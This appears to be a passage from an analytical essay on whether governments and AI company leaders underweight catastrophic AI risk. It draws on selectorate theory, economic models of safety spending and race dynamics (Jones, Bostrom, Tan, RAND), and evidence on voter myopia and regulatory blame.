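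Olson's account of lobbies fits better. He argues that special interest groups largely determine policy in the areas they care about, even in democracies, and that they have almost no reason to consider how their gains harm other people. A group with 1% of national income bears 1% of any loss to the country. It would therefore have a reason to seek an exemption from safety testing worth $1 billion to its members unless the expected damage to the country exceeded $100 billion. This resembles the economic argument about companies that pay for only part of the harm they do, except that here the companies use the government to avoid paying.

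China has a single ruling party and no competitive national elections, so the argument from small coalitions applies to it more directly. But its selectorate (S) and winning coalition (W) are hard to identify. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest in one article that the selectorate of a single-party state consists of people with positions such as party membership, and in another that the Soviet selectorate was nearly the entire electorate, since almost anyone had some chance of rising. The predicted loyalty of the leader's supporters depends on which is right. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether either concept is useful in authoritarian systems where formal institutions do not determine who takes power.

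How large the coalition is may also change, and *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* predicts that AI will shrink it.

### People outside every coalition

Foreigners are not part of the coalitions that choose American or Chinese leaders. Suppose the safety measure in the first example also gave a benefit of 0.1 to each of a million people abroad. Its total value would rise from 1,000 to 101,000, but a leader with 50 supporters would still reject it, and the switch to accepting it would still come at 200 supporters. Even if every adult in the country could vote, the benefit to people abroad would not affect the leader's choice.

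Foreigners benefit when the same measure protects them and the coalition. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon protects people everywhere, because an epidemic would cross borders. Foreigners have much less protection when a government can protect the coalition without protecting them, for example by requiring a developer to prevent attacks on domestic companies but not on foreign ones. A ruler's encompassing interest has the same limit, since he usually collects no tax abroad, although he may lose trade if a disaster ruins a foreign customer.

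People not yet born cannot support or desert a leader either, but a ruler who expects his family to inherit may look after them, since he has some reason to leave his heir a productive country. Olson thinks this is one reason subjects have wished their kings long lives and accepted dynasties, even though the king's son was almost certainly not the ablest person for the job.

### Who keeps the head of an AI company in office

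The theory is also meant to apply to companies. An excerpt from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular book by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, profiles Hewlett-Packard and its former chief executive Carly Fiorina (reprinted in Porter & Company, 2024). Her board removed her in 2005. According to INSEAD's *Board Leadership Successions at Hewlett-Packard* (2016), the share price was rising at the time, but she had fallen out with Walter Hewlett, the president of a foundation that owned 10% of the stock. Tom Perkins, a director, instead said in the magazine *Chief Executive* that she was removed because the company was falling behind. He also recalled a colleague who said that his only role on the board was to support her. Whichever account is right, she needed the support of a few directors and lost it.

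The chief executive of a frontier developer also depends on a small group. Her selectorate is the directors and the shareholders or trustees who choose them. Her winning coalition is the directors whose support she needs to keep her job, and the shareholders or trustees whose support those directors need to stay on the board. She also needs key staff, even though they may have no formal vote, because the company cannot train leading models if its best researchers leave. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders and the trustees who elect most of the board are together a small group.

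The chief executive can reward this group with shares, pay, promotion and computing power for their own projects. A higher share price benefits all the owners at once, so it works like a public good within the company. But people harmed by the company's products are not in the selectorate. If every small shareholder gained a real say in who runs the company, the chief executive would have more reason to raise the share price, but no more reason to protect a hospital from hackers unless the attack hurt the company. A larger coalition in a country includes more of the people a disaster would harm, while a larger coalition in a company mostly adds people who profit from the product.

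Loyalty is probably weaker in AI companies than in dictatorships, because a researcher whom rivals want to hire loses little by leaving. That gives staff some influence over safety if they care about it. Leicht describes employees of frontier developers as deeply convinced of AI's importance and thinks many might spend their coming windfalls on trying to improve things. Before a company goes public, the prospect of that money gives staff a reason to avoid trouble, but once they have sold their shares, they can afford to resign in protest. A chief executive whose best researchers would leave over a reckless release has to be cautious to keep them, just as she has to pay them, so what a coalition's members want can matter as much as its size.

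### From public goods to disasters that have never happened

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list public goods such as education, public health and the rule of law. People use these all the time and notice when they get worse. Preventing an AI catastrophe is a public good by definition, but leaders with large coalitions will not necessarily provide it, because nobody can tell from a year without a catastrophe whether the precautions worked or there was no danger in the first place.

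Supporters in the model know exactly what each leader's offer is worth to them. In the first example they valued the safety measure at 0.1, perhaps because it lowered the chance of a disaster by 1 in 100 and each of them would lose 10 in the disaster. If they thought it lowered the chance by only 1 in 1,000, they would value it at 0.01, and the leader would need more than 2,000 supporters before she bought it. If they did not think about the disaster at all, she would never buy it, however large her coalition. Whether voters neglect prevention in this way is an empirical question, and selectorate theory makes no assumption about it.

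A leader who misjudges the probability of a harm, as her supporters do, is making a different error from one who judges it correctly but skips a protective measure because nobody will reward her for it. Only the second leader is underweighting the harm. A larger coalition would not correct either error if the new members were no better informed.

Rare disasters also tend to happen in someone else's term. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and leaders count only the damage that occurs while they are in office. The chance is about 4% over four years and 26% over thirty. An elected leader with a four-year term, whose majority has a four-fifths share of national income, would count about 3% of the damage. A secure autocrat with a one-third share who expected to rule for thirty years would count about 9%, because his longer time in office would more than offset his smaller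 share.

Olson acknowledges that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than typical autocrats. But an autocrat who fears a coup can become as short-sighted as a roving bandit, and one who expected to last only four years would count little more than 1% of the damage in this example. A democratic leader may also look further ahead than her own term if her party expects to compete for decades. How far ahead leaders look matters less if a catastrophe could come within a few years, as the experts in the Delphi study thought possible.

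These complications let the theory fit almost any AI policy after the fact. Someone could attribute an autocrat's strict regulation of AI to his encompassing interest, or the lack of it to his small coalition. The Independent Institute's reviewer found *The Logic of Political Survival* persuasive, including its statistical tests, but complained that it sometimes seemed to explain historical events after they had happened instead of deducing them from the model. To avoid that with AI, someone would have to say in advance who is in the coalition, what its members believe about the danger, and how long the leader expects to stay in power.

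## The case that shared danger makes decision-makers careful

An AI disaster that killed everyone would kill the people who built the system and the officials who allowed it, so even a completely selfish leader has a reason to prevent it. If this is right, the economic and political arguments may explain why leaders neglect cyberattacks or false outputs, but they do not apply to human extinction.

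In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), Tan describes, and then disputes, "a widely held intuition" that a large enough catastrophe would hold back the race to build powerful AI. He begins with a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so they at least know that people take the danger seriously.

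The argument holds even if leaders care only about themselves. Suppose everyone values their present life at 100, safe AI would add 5 to each life, and death counts as zero. If the chance of extinction is 3%, releasing the AI is worth 0.97 × 105, or about 102, so everyone gains. At 6% it is worth about 99, so everyone loses. A selfish company head counts only her own death out of 8 billion, but she also counts only her own benefit, so she reaches the same answer as everyone else unless she misjudges the probability.

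The argument applies only to dangers that leaders cannot escape. A disaster could leave a company's owners alive but do far more damage than the company could pay for, and most of the harm would fall on other people. A leader who expected to survive an epidemic in a private shelter would have less to fear than the public.

### What selfish people would pay for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much people who cared only about their own survival should spend to reduce the risk. American government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American output per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next 10 to 20 years, people might reasonably spend 5% to 10% of their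 income each year to reduce it.

That would be a waste if the money did nothing, so Jones also considers how well spending works. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

If a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1%, and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, then spending about 1.8% of national income to reduce the risk is justified. These estimates of effectiveness, risk and the value of life are deliberately low.

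In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Jones's main case starts with a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

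Nobody knows the true figures, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with initial risks between 0% and 2% and wide ranges for most of the other inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of national income and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of its output by limiting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

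These figures show what selfish people should want to do together. But safety is a public good, so each person would prefer to let others pay for it. A company head can change the risk by herself, but if she pays for a precaution, she counts only her own improved chance of survival as a benefit.

Suppose more testing would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but cost a decision-maker $5 million in lost share value. If she values her life at $10 million, the testing is worth $10,000 to her, and she will skip it. It is worth the same to each of about 340 million other Americans, or $3.4 trillion in total. Jones writes that there are "clearly huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs", and he does not conclude that self-interest will make developers careful enough.

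### When the decider has more to gain

The company head in the first example agreed with the public because she gained only as much as they did. In reality she might also gain wealth, power and fame, while she still has only one life to lose. If L is the value of her present life and G is what safe AI would add to it, the highest chance of extinction she should accept is

G / (L + G)

| Who decides | Value of present life (L) | Gain from safe AI (G) | Highest risk accepted |
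|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| A company head who expects to become richer | 100 | 20 | 16.7% |
| A company head who expects great power and fame | 100 | 50 | 33.3% |

If the chance of extinction were 10%, both company heads would release the AI and the ordinary person would refuse. The company heads would be underweighting the harm to everyone else, although they fear death as much as anyone does.

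How much a rich person gains from more money is open to dispute. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* what chance of extinction people should accept in return for rapid economic growth. The answer depends on risk aversion, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is 2 or more, no amount of money can raise wellbeing above a certain level.

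Jones supposes that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. People with risk aversion just above 1 should then accept up to a 35% chance of extinction. The limit falls to 4.9% when risk aversion is 2 and to 1.9% when it is 3.

His formula also implies that the rich should usually be more careful than the poor. With risk aversion of 2, an average American has a wellbeing of 6 out of a maximum of 7. Unlimited wealth would add at most 1, so she should accept a risk of up to 1 in 7, or about 14%, if she ignores the growth that would happen without AI. Someone who consumes 100 times as much has a wellbeing of 6.99 and should accept only about 0.14%.

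A company head that rich would also pay more for testing than the earlier example suggested. With risk aversion of 2, the formula implies that she should value her life at more than $100 billion when weighing a small reduction in risk, so she should be willing to give up $5 million for the extra testing. With risk aversion of 1, she would value her life at about $1.8 billion and the testing at about $1.8 million, so she would still skip it.

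Money is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect recklessness from people who are already very rich, unless their risk aversion is low. Power and fame are stronger reasons. Jones's formula covers only consumption, but a founder who has all the money she wants may still care enormously about who controls the world's most powerful technology, and may want to stop a particular rival from controlling it.

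### When the prize is a longer life

AI might also help people live longer, and extra years do not lose value the way extra money does. Jones considers an AI that speeds up growth and also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The longer lives raise the acceptable chance of extinction from 4.9% to 29% with risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with risk aversion of 3.

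Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the dangers of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) widely known, takes this much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to surgery that may kill a patient who would otherwise die of a heart condition.

In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

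(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. A more general version includes the quality of life (q) and the annual death rate (m), with 0 for the world before superintelligence and 1 for the world after a successful launch:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

The acceptable risk is still high if the gains are much smaller. It is 33% if people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and 67% if those years would also be twice as good.

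These calculations compare launching immediately with never launching, but Bostrom also calculates how long people should wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% today. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year, so waiting a year improves their chance of reaching the longer life only if the risk falls by more than about two percentage points. For someone with 20 years left, the chance of dying is about 5%, and the risk would have to fall by about four points. An elderly president therefore has a selfish reason to hurry that most citizens do not share.

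Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. It is also longer when years in the distant future are given less weight. In many of his cases, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

If Bostrom is right, a leader who accepts a 20% chance of extinction may not be underweighting the danger, because selfish citizens who understood the choice might accept it too. But if he is right, the argument that leaders will be careful because they could die is also much weaker. They will die anyway without some medical breakthrough, so wanting to live can be a reason to develop AI faster.

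A leader also decides for people who would refuse the risk. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and attributes it to both Bostrom and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Haggstrom is 58, and thinks Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether AI kills Haggstrom before he is 65. In Bostrom's model, people his age should want faster development than young people do. Haggstrom may object because he thinks the danger is greater than in Bostrom's examples, or because he cares about more than his own lifespan, but he has no say in Anthropic's decisions whatever his reasons.

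Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is one decision-maker who knows of the argument. He summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*, 2026), including its warning that a pause carries risks of its own. His summary does not show that he agrees with the paper or that it has affected Anthropic's decisions.

### People who are not yet alive

A selfish leader has no reason to count people who would be born after her death, and extinction would prevent them from living. Philosophers disagree about whether that harms them, but anyone who gives their lives some value should be more cautious than such a leader. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population to his 2025 model, the best level of safety spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of national income.

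*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* also finds a gap between selfish people and humanity as a whole. In this model, a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people should take even larger risks. This is because a selfish person with 40 years left can lose only those years, while humanity could lose every future generation.

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a full answer would have to include other important factors, and says he left the interests of future people for later work. In 2003 he argued that a lower risk of extinction could justify even very long delays to technology if future people count.

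But future people might not always want more caution. Jones considers an AI that delivers unlimited consumption, and assumes people have a risk aversion of 2. When he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable chance of extinction falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen life. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable chance rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

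That surprising result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a 20-year delay made AI safer, nearly all future people would be born after the delay and still get the longer lives. People alive today would bear most of the loss from waiting, and leaders and voters might refuse to accept it for the sake of people they will never meet.

### When a rival would take the same risk

In the calculations so far, a leader can avoid the danger by holding back. Tan considers a leader who expects a rival to release its own system if she does not release hers. His model has two competitors, either companies or countries. V is the value of winning, I is the cost of deploying the AI, π is the chance that it is safe, and D is the loss that each side would suffer in a disaster. If the AI is safe, the loser receives a share S of the prize.

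The side that deploys first can expect

(1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

The side that comes second can expect

S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π) · D, is the same in both lines. When a competitor compares going first with going second, it cancels out. Going first is better once the prize exceeds

V = I / ((1 − 2S) · π)

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 0.8, and disaster would cost each side 500. A competitor then deploys once the prize exceeds 10 / 0.8, or 12.5. For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the prize would have to cover the expected loss from disaster as well:

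V = (I + (1 − π) · D) / ((1 − S) · π)

This comes to (10 + 100) / 0.8, or 137.5. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region". If the prize is 50, for example, going first is worth −70 and going second is worth −100. Each side prefers to go first, although both would do better if neither deployed, since each would then get zero.

If the cost of disaster doubles to 1,000, deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the prize exceeds 262.5, but each side still deploys at 12.5. The greater danger makes neither side more careful, and it widens the range of prizes at which both sides deploy even though they expect to regret it.

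Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive. If waiting is worth zero, the expected loss counts only against striking first, so it does not cancel out. With the same numbers, a country would need a prize of 137.5 to justify a first strike, and a more destructive war would raise that figure.

A leader in Tan's race can give full weight to her own death and still deploy. Counting 8 billion other deaths would not change her choice, because she expects the same chance of those deaths if her rival deploys first. She deploys because neither side can stop the other, not because she underweights the harm.

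### Whether waiting changes the danger

Tan assumes that AI becomes safer as researchers spend longer on it. But his result depends on comparing going first with going second at the same moment, as though a rival would immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. This is a strong assumption, and it means that a competitor who waits gets no benefit from the extra research time.

Suppose instead that the rival would deploy later, when the chance of safety had risen to 0.9. Going second would then carry an expected loss of 50 instead of 100. Going first is better only if 0.8 · V − 110 is greater than −50, which requires a prize V above 75. If the cost of disaster doubles, the prize has to exceed 137.5, so a larger danger again discourages going first.

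With S = 0, a single formula covers all these cases. If e is the amount by which deploying now raises the chance of disaster, compared with waiting, a competitor deploys once the prize exceeds

V = (I + e · D) / π

| What happens if this side waits | Extra chance of disaster from deploying now (e) | Prize needed if D = 500 | Prize needed if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys | 20 points | 137.5 | 262.5 |
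| The rival deploys later, with a 0.9 chance of safety | 10 points | 75 | 137.5 |
| The rival deploys now, with a 0.8 chance of safety | None | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Shared danger therefore restrains a leader only to the extent that her restraint makes disaster less likely. If a rival is a few weeks behind and would use those weeks to raise its chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.81, the required prize is only 18.75. If the rival is years behind, or a government might stop it from deploying at all, waiting can reduce the danger much more. Tan himself accepts a version of this point. A leader who could verify that her rival was far behind would have time to put safety first, though she might rush again once the rival came close.

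The test also weakens Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race. He expects such a disaster mainly to persuade people that a larger one would be very harmful, and he argues that this harm cancels out of the choice between racing and waiting. That is true if the rival would immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. But if waiting makes disaster less likely, a competitor who becomes more afraid of disaster should wait longer.

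Even when waiting has no effect on the danger, a penalty that falls on only one side deters deployment. If the competitor that deployed an unsafe system lost an extra 100 that its rival did not, the prize needed to make deploying worthwhile would rise from 12.5 to 37.5. This penalty is much smaller than the shared loss of 500, but unlike that loss, it does not cancel out when a competitor compares deploying with waiting. Tan suggests that developers hand over the money before deployment, since nobody could collect it after extinction. Sharing the prize would also encourage waiting. If the loser received 40% of it, each side would wait until the prize exceeded 62.5.

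### When both sides fear disaster

A leader's restraint might also persuade her rival to hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, examines this possibility. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the paper's model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up by spending less on reducing the risks. Exactly one of them develops it first.

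The paper finds that countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived added danger. When the danger outweighs the advantage, they may still speed up, but an agreement to go slowly becomes more stable.

A simplified game between two countries shows why both outcomes are possible. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If both countries are careful, each has an equal chance of winning, so each can expect 50. A country that hurries alone is certain to win, but if either hurries, both suffer an expected loss from the extra danger.

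| What the countries do | Extra danger costs each country 20 | Extra danger costs each country 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One hurries alone | 80 for that country, −20 for the other | −20 for that country, −120 for the other |
| Both hurry | 30 each | −70 each |

When the harm from the extra danger is 20, each country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and end up worse off than if both had been careful, like the two level teams in the earlier race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 120, each country should do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival is careful, hurrying would turn a gain of 50 into a loss of 20. If the rival hurries, hurrying too would mean losing 70 rather than 120.

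In the second case, the outcome depends on trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China face such a "trust dilemma" over superintelligence. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that governments want above all to survive. The paper argues that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between the great powers or loss of control over the AI, and that a government that wants to survive should therefore prefer an agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding extinction risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

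Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion than Abraham and colleagues largely because he considers a later stage of competition. They ask whether two countries will begin to race, while he asks what a competitor should do once it expects its rival to deploy regardless. Before that point, fear of disaster can support an agreement if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Without such checks, leaders who sincerely call for everyone to slow down may keep racing themselves.

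### Leaders who think they are safer than their rivals

Shared danger can even make a leader hurry if she thinks her rival's system is more dangerous than her own. Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of disaster multiplied by the difference in safety:

D · (π of her own system − π of the rival's system)

Suppose she gives her own system a 0.8 chance of being safe and her rival's 0.7. With a disaster cost of 500, the saviour premium is 50. That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so she should deploy even if winning is worth nothing. The prize she requires falls from 12.5 to −50. If the disaster cost doubles, it falls to −112.5, so a greater fear of disaster makes her willing to give up more to go first.

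Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. They cannot all be right that their own company is the safest. Suppose two companies' systems each have a 75% chance of being safe, but each leader believes the chance is 80% for their own system and 70% for the other. Each will hurry to protect the world from the other's system, and the world will face a 25% chance of disaster that more research might have reduced.

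Each leader in this example has misjudged a probability, but neither underweights the harm. Making them care more about other people's deaths would only make them hurry more. They may also be comparing the wrong systems. A leader should compare her system today with her rival's on the day the rival would deploy it. If the rival's chance of safety would have risen from 0.7 to 0.85 by then, she should wait unless the prize exceeds 43.75, and a greater fear of disaster should make her wait longer. Independent tests of both systems could correct either mistake if the leaders believed the results.

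## The case that more accountability would not improve decisions

The economic and political arguments that accountability would make leaders more careful hold only if the people exposed to the danger reward caution and punish recklessness, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Voters often ignore prevention. They may also blame officials so heavily for accidents that officials block useful products. The threat of losing office can also push leaders into bad decisions.

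### What American voters reward

Natural disasters are a good test of how voters treat prevention, because they keep happening and governments can spend money before or after they strike. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending came after a disaster and went mostly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

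Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there was higher than usual. A simple comparison between counties would be misleading, because some always favour one party or always flood. Healy and Malhotra also allowed for national swings between elections, disaster damage, and the party's previous vote in the county.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent nationwide. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even for large projects or for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, for which a president could most easily claim credit.

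Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it reduced disaster damage by about $7 in a single election cycle and by about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and for wear on things like levees. The government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, while disasters did $16.5 billion of damage. At a return of $15 per dollar, spending another $1 per person on preparedness, or about $291 million, would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion. The true gain would probably have been smaller, because $15 is an average and governments tend to build the most urgent projects first.

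The voters responded about as much to relief from earlier years as to relief in the year before the election, so forgetfulness does not seem to explain their behaviour. Who received the money mattered more. Payments to individuals won votes, but relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, did not. This fits poorly with selectorate theory, which predicts that a leader who needs millions of supporters will win them with public goods.

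A severe disaster can make voters care about prevention for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in their own state. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the true fall may have been smaller. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so voters have even less reason to think about preventing one.

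Voters may care about prevention without voting on it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. This is compatible with the election results if people favour preparedness when asked but do not notice which politicians provided it. Healy and Malhotra found a hint that publicity might help. In the late 1990s the Clinton administration gave 57 communities preparedness grants and involved local leaders and businesses in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in those communities than elsewhere, although other differences between the places could explain this.

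A president who rejects a project that saves $15 for every dollar spent, because it wins no votes, is underweighting the harm to the public. But these results do not show that a president who never faced an election would have spent more on preparedness, since abolishing elections would remove the reward for relief without creating one for prevention.

### Blame without credit

Voters can also make officials too cautious. Suppose an official has to decide whether to allow a product that would bring the public a benefit of 10 but has a 5% chance of causing a harm of 100. The average harm is 5, so the public would gain 5 on balance and the official should approve it. But if the product works, people mostly thank the company, and the official gets only a tenth of the credit. If it fails, she gets all the blame. Her own expected result is

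0.1 · 10 − 0.05 · 100 = 1 − 5 = −4

She therefore refuses. She is giving the harm more weight than the people exposed to it would, which is the opposite of underweighting.

| Share of credit | Share of blame | Official's expected result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 5 | Approve |
| A tenth | All | −4 | Refuse |
| A tenth | A tenth | 0.5 | Approve |
| All | A tenth | 9.5 | Approve |

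The balance between credit and blame matters more than the amount of either. If the official's career depended twice as much on the decision and the imbalance stayed the same, −4 would become −8 and she would refuse more firmly. An official who got all the credit and a tenth of the blame would make the opposite mistake, approving the product even at a 50% chance of harm, when the public would lose 40 on average.

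The standard example is drug approval. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims and their families know whom to blame, but when it delays a good one, the patients who die waiting may never learn that the drug would have saved them. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied a 1962 American law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Afterwards, the number of new drugs fell by more than half, and he calculated that the law had cost patients more than it had saved them.

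Some evidence points the other way. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the market before the law passed. Fear of blame also did not stop the agency from approving the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker withdrew it five years later because it increased the risk of heart attacks.

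Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, found that the answer depends on the disease. They calculated how large a chance of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept, weighing that mistake against rejecting a useful one. The usual limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best limit was about 25%, so the FDA was much too strict. For prostate cancer it was below 2.5%, so the FDA was slightly too lenient. Fear of blame alone would not make a regulator too lenient, but a habit of applying one standard to every disease would explain both errors.

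An AI regulator, by contrast, might get more blame for delay than for harm. Millions of people already use AI products and would notice if a regulator took them away, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. The regulator would get less blame for delaying a model that nobody has used yet, because its benefits are still as hypothetical as those of an unapproved drug.

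### When a leader has little left to lose

The threat of removal gives most leaders a reason to avoid disasters, but it can lead a leader who expects to lose office anyway to risk one. Suppose a president has a 10% chance of re-election. She could order a project that has a 30% chance of bringing the public a gain of 50 and a 70% chance of causing a loss of 100. On average the public would lose 55. But voters will re-elect her if the project succeeds and remove her if it fails, so ordering it triples her chance of staying in office. A president with an 80% chance of re-election would refuse, because the project would cut her chance to 30%.

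Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse it in foreign wars, where the head of state usually knows far more than the public about whether intervention makes sense. A leader who is losing a war and expects voters to remove her for it may keep fighting for a small chance of victory. Since she already expects to lose office, a worse defeat would harm the country more without adding to her own punishment. She is in much the same position as a judgment-proof company, which pays nothing more once the damage it causes passes a certain point.

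Voters cannot solve this simply by promising to keep leaders who lose wars, because they would then have less power to deter reckless leaders from starting them. They could do better by treating a leader who stops early less harshly than one who carries on and fails, but they would need to know when stopping was the right choice.

The same reasoning applies to a chief executive whose board will dismiss her unless the company catches up with its rivals. Releasing a poorly tested model might be her only chance of keeping the job, and giving shareholders more power to remove her could make the release more likely. A founder whom nobody can dismiss does not have this reason to take the risk, although she may have others.

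### Popular decisions that leaders know are wrong

A secure leader may still choose badly if voters are mistaken. *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) uses "pandering" to mean choosing the policy voters think is best when the leader knows another would serve them better. Snyder (2011) describes how Earl Warren faced a difficult re-election campaign as governor of California in 1950, when many voters feared communism. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear they were not communists, seven months after he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers. His later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

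Leaders have a reason to pander because voters judge unpopular choices more harshly than popular ones. In a model by Ashworth and Shotts that Snyder describes, voters re-elect a leader who made the popular choice unless someone proves her wrong, but re-elect a leader who made the unpopular choice only if someone proves her right.

Let p be the leader's confidence that the unpopular choice is correct, and q the chance that voters learn the truth before the election. Her chance of re-election is p · q if she makes the unpopular choice and 1 − p · q if she makes the popular one. If she is 80% sure and voters have a 30% chance of learning the truth, following her own judgment gives her a 24% chance of re-election, while pandering gives her 76%. The unpopular choice helps her only when

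p · q > 1/2

At 80% confidence, voters would need more than a 62.5% chance of learning the truth in time.

Elections are a poor check on precautions against rare disasters because voters seldom find out whether the precautions were needed. A president who blocks a dangerous AI model may be proved right only if someone else releases a similar one and it causes a disaster. Pandering to voters can make AI policy more reckless or more cautious, depending on whether voters want less or more caution than the leader does.

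Leaders also resist public opinion more often than this simple version suggests. Canes-Wrone and colleagues find that an executive can sometimes improve her chance of re-election by choosing an unpopular policy that is in the public interest. In later work, Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise, they found that presidents with approval ratings well above or well below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. A very popular president can lose some votes and still win, while a very unpopular one may have few votes left to protect.

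Politicians can still pander to voters when the press is well informed or when decisions are made collectively. A well-informed press usually reduces pandering because it makes voters more likely to learn the truth. But Ashworth and Shotts find that it can backfire, because a leader may avoid a sound but unpopular policy for fear that journalists will wrongly criticise it. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models a legislature in which members sometimes have an electoral reason to misrepresent their evidence so that their colleagues adopt a popular policy.

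### The philosophical case against requiring democracy

If elections have these faults, a just society might not need to give everyone an equal vote. Porter and Gibbons argue for that possibility in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it or which generation they would belong to. He thought they would insist on equal political rights, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons think they would have three reasons not to insist on them.

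- They would care a great deal about existential risk, which Porter and Gibbons define as the risk of permanently destroying humanity's ability to act justly and pursue its own idea of a good life. Extinction would do this, but so would worldwide oppression from which nobody could recover.
- Democracies make decisions badly when a danger is distant, unlikely or complicated. A single vote almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study policy or to question beliefs that their friends share. Politicians gain from benefits that arrive before the next election and can leave the costs to people who cannot yet vote.
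- Other systems might have fewer of these faults while protecting every liberty except an equal vote, and nobody knows which system would reduce existential risk the most.

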